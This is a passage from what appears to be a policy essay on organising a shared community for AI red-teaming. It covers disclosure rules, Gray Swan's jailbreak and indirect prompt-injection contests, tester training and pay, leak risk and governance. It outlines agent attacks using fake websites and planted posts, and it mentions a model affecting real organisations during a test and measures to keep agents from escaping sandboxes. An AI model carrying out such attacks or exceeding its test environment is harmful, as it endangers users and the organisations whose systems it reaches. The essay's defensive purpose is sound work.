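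Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws, and puts most problems with models' behaviour and safeguards in the second group. Transluce tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it tells the public. These vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that could help someone with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. The policy is also meant to protect Transluce's freedom to publish its research.

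This division is sensible because advance warning is most useful when publishing a flaw would help criminals. A company doesn't need weeks of notice before researchers publish a finding that its chatbot flatters users. But Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also requires a specific and feasible technical fix. Some forms of prompt injection may have no such fix, yet developers could still use a warning to limit what their agents can do. A common rule should therefore depend on whether early notice would reduce harm, even when no fix is available.

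### Gray Swan's Arena

The closest thing to a working community is the Arena, an online platform where people compete to make AI models break their rules. The security company Gray Swan launched it in September 2024 and relaunched it in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that about 15,000 people have joined, counting members of its channel on the chat service Discord. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a marketing page, puts the number at more than 23,000.

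Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists 464 red teamers in a contest it reported in March 2026, about 3% of the Discord membership. They made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of nearly 600 each. The number of contest participants is a better measure of the community's capacity than the number of Discord members.

The Arena relaunched with its largest contest so far, which had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. The subject was indirect prompt injection, and Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until November 2. The contest offers a practical answer to both questions left open in 2020. Its subject is narrow and matters to all four sponsors, and participants attack models with their safeguards on, so the companies don't have to reveal much to each other.

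Gray Swan also runs private contests for leading developers, where some of the most sensitive work happens. These contests sometimes use models that have no safeguards, and they admit only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. This is a reasonable way to handle a dangerous model, but a tester who learns something important may not be able to tell the rest of the community. The people with the deepest experience may therefore contribute the least to shared knowledge. Sponsors could reduce this loss by agreeing in advance that a general description of each flaw will become public after a fixed time.

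The Arena also requires a person to direct each AI agent that testers bring, and Gray Swan bans anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves. Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments to check that agents can't escape, and monitors them during contests. Any shared community will need such rules, given that Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations during a test that experts ran.

### Finding and training testers

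Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. In 2024 the targets were mostly chatbots, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Models have since become much more resistant, and an attack on an agent may require a fake website, a planted forum post and an understanding of the agent's tools. Fredrikson said the membership would "definitely" be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested.

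The contest figures fit this account. Almost 2,000 people entered the spring 2025 agent contest, while 464 entered the one reported a year later. However, the contests differed, so the drop may have other causes.

Fredrikson still thinks that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. In June 2025 Gray Swan introduced weekly challenges to teach people the work. The new Arena adds exercises for beginners, certificates and a way for the best participants to be invited to test real systems. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a contest in which people and AI agents break into simulated networks, also offers top performers a chance at confidential contracts. Other companies have started recruiting in similar ways. The security company CrowdStrike has *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an online game with $100,000 in prizes that it says "anyone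 who can type" can play.

Contests are good at finding talent in unexpected places, such as a Melbourne law office, but less good at teaching people to write a clear report, estimate a success rate or judge whether an answer is dangerous. They also favour people with free time and good English. Microsoft's grants to university laboratories on six continents could help find testers whom contests miss, because researchers there already know the local languages and risks, though the grants don't require them to train anyone.

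AI will change the kind of people the community needs. In December 2025, Gray Swan reported that purpose-built AI agents in a study with Stanford were better than most human professionals at breaking into real systems, at a fraction of the cost. Automated attackers have improved since. A training programme should probably spend less time on writing many versions of a prompt and more on directing agents, checking their results and noticing kinds of harm that nobody specified in advance.

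### Pay and care

Prizes are an unreliable income. If Gray Swan divided its $300,000 equally among 15,000 members, each would get $20. Divided among 464 active participants, it would come to about $650 each, and most of the money in such contests goes to a minority. Few people can build a career on that. Prizes also pay for finding flaws but not for much of the other useful work, such as retesting repairs, removing duplicates and teaching beginners. A shared body should pay for these tasks by the hour.

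Freelance testers are also easy to overlook when the work is distressing. An employer can notice that someone has spent a month reading violent material, but there may be nobody keeping track of a freelancer who tests for three companies in turn. A shared body could limit how much of this work each tester does across all its projects, and pay for counselling that continues after a contract ends. Its standard non-disclosure agreement should explicitly let testers talk to a therapist and to other testers on the same project. These measures would be an easy place to start because they don't require companies to reveal anything to each other.

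### Could pooled findings leak to attackers?

Sharing flaws is risky because more people will know about them before anyone has fixed them. A database of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target, and a thief could use a jailbreak written in plain language immediately. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising reports creates this risk, and that people could abuse a system that distributes them.

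A report is more likely to leak before the repair if more organisations receive it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three recipients and about 26% with 30. FLARE-AI's ability to reach dozens of organisations is therefore dangerous when a flaw is serious, though valuable when it is harmless. Its design reduces the risk because there is no central store to steal, and incident databases can receive only the public part of a report while developers get the technical details.

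Ordinary software offers a model for handling the most serious cases. This autumn a coalition fixed critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers led the repair while security companies, including Wiz and Cloudflare, helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since used this experience to draw up a five-stage plan in which the maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. For a flaw shared by several AI models, the affected developers and one coordinator could be told first, then the companies that build products on those models, and everyone else on the publication date.

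The PHP case also weakens the argument for secrecy. The security firm Calif found a critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently discovered both vulnerabilities that the coalition was fixing. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw within a short time, an attacker with a similar model may find it too. Withholding a report from an affected company therefore leaves its users exposed and may not keep the attack from criminals.

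As AI has made flaws easier to discover, Anthropic has shortened the deadline it gives other organisations from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). AI developers should accept similar deadlines for flaws in their own models, at least when a repair is possible. On balance, the objection is a good reason to limit who sees a working attack and for how long, but affected developers should still be informed.

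### Who would run it and who would pay?

The leading developers have the money and expertise to set up the community themselves, but a body they controlled would raise the antitrust problem again and might be reluctant to embarrass its members. A company such as Gray Swan can organise good contests, but it earns money from developers and has commercial reasons to keep some methods secret. A government agency could demand more cooperation, though some foreign companies and independent hackers would hesitate to report unfixed flaws to it.

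The CERT Coordination Center is a better candidate for coordinating reports. It belongs to a university and has already contacted competing AI developers. Its note on the 2025 jailbreaks lists CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as sponsor, so the center still depends partly on politics. MITRE can maintain the catalogue, while universities and several competing firms train testers and run contests. Dividing the testing among different organizations would help prevent the uniformity that Brundage and colleagues warned about.

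Voluntary funding is unlikely to last. Suppose coordination costs $10 million a year and saves each of five developers $3 million. Together they save $15 million, but no developer would pay the whole bill alone, and each would be better off if the other four paid. A compulsory levy on large developers, like the one proposed for assessors, would solve this. If it rose with revenue, small companies could join cheaply, as the 2020 proposal intended. Outside testers should have seats on the governing board, and developers should not have a majority, because the board would have to decide when a slow company had run out of time.

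The coordinator would also need some power to require developers to answer. A law or contract could require them to confirm within a few days that they had received a report, and to state by the publication date whether they had reproduced the flaw and what they had changed. Developers wouldn't have to reveal how their models work. If such a rule had existed in 2025, customers of all seven companies that the CERT Coordination Center contacted could have learned whether the jailbreaks still worked.
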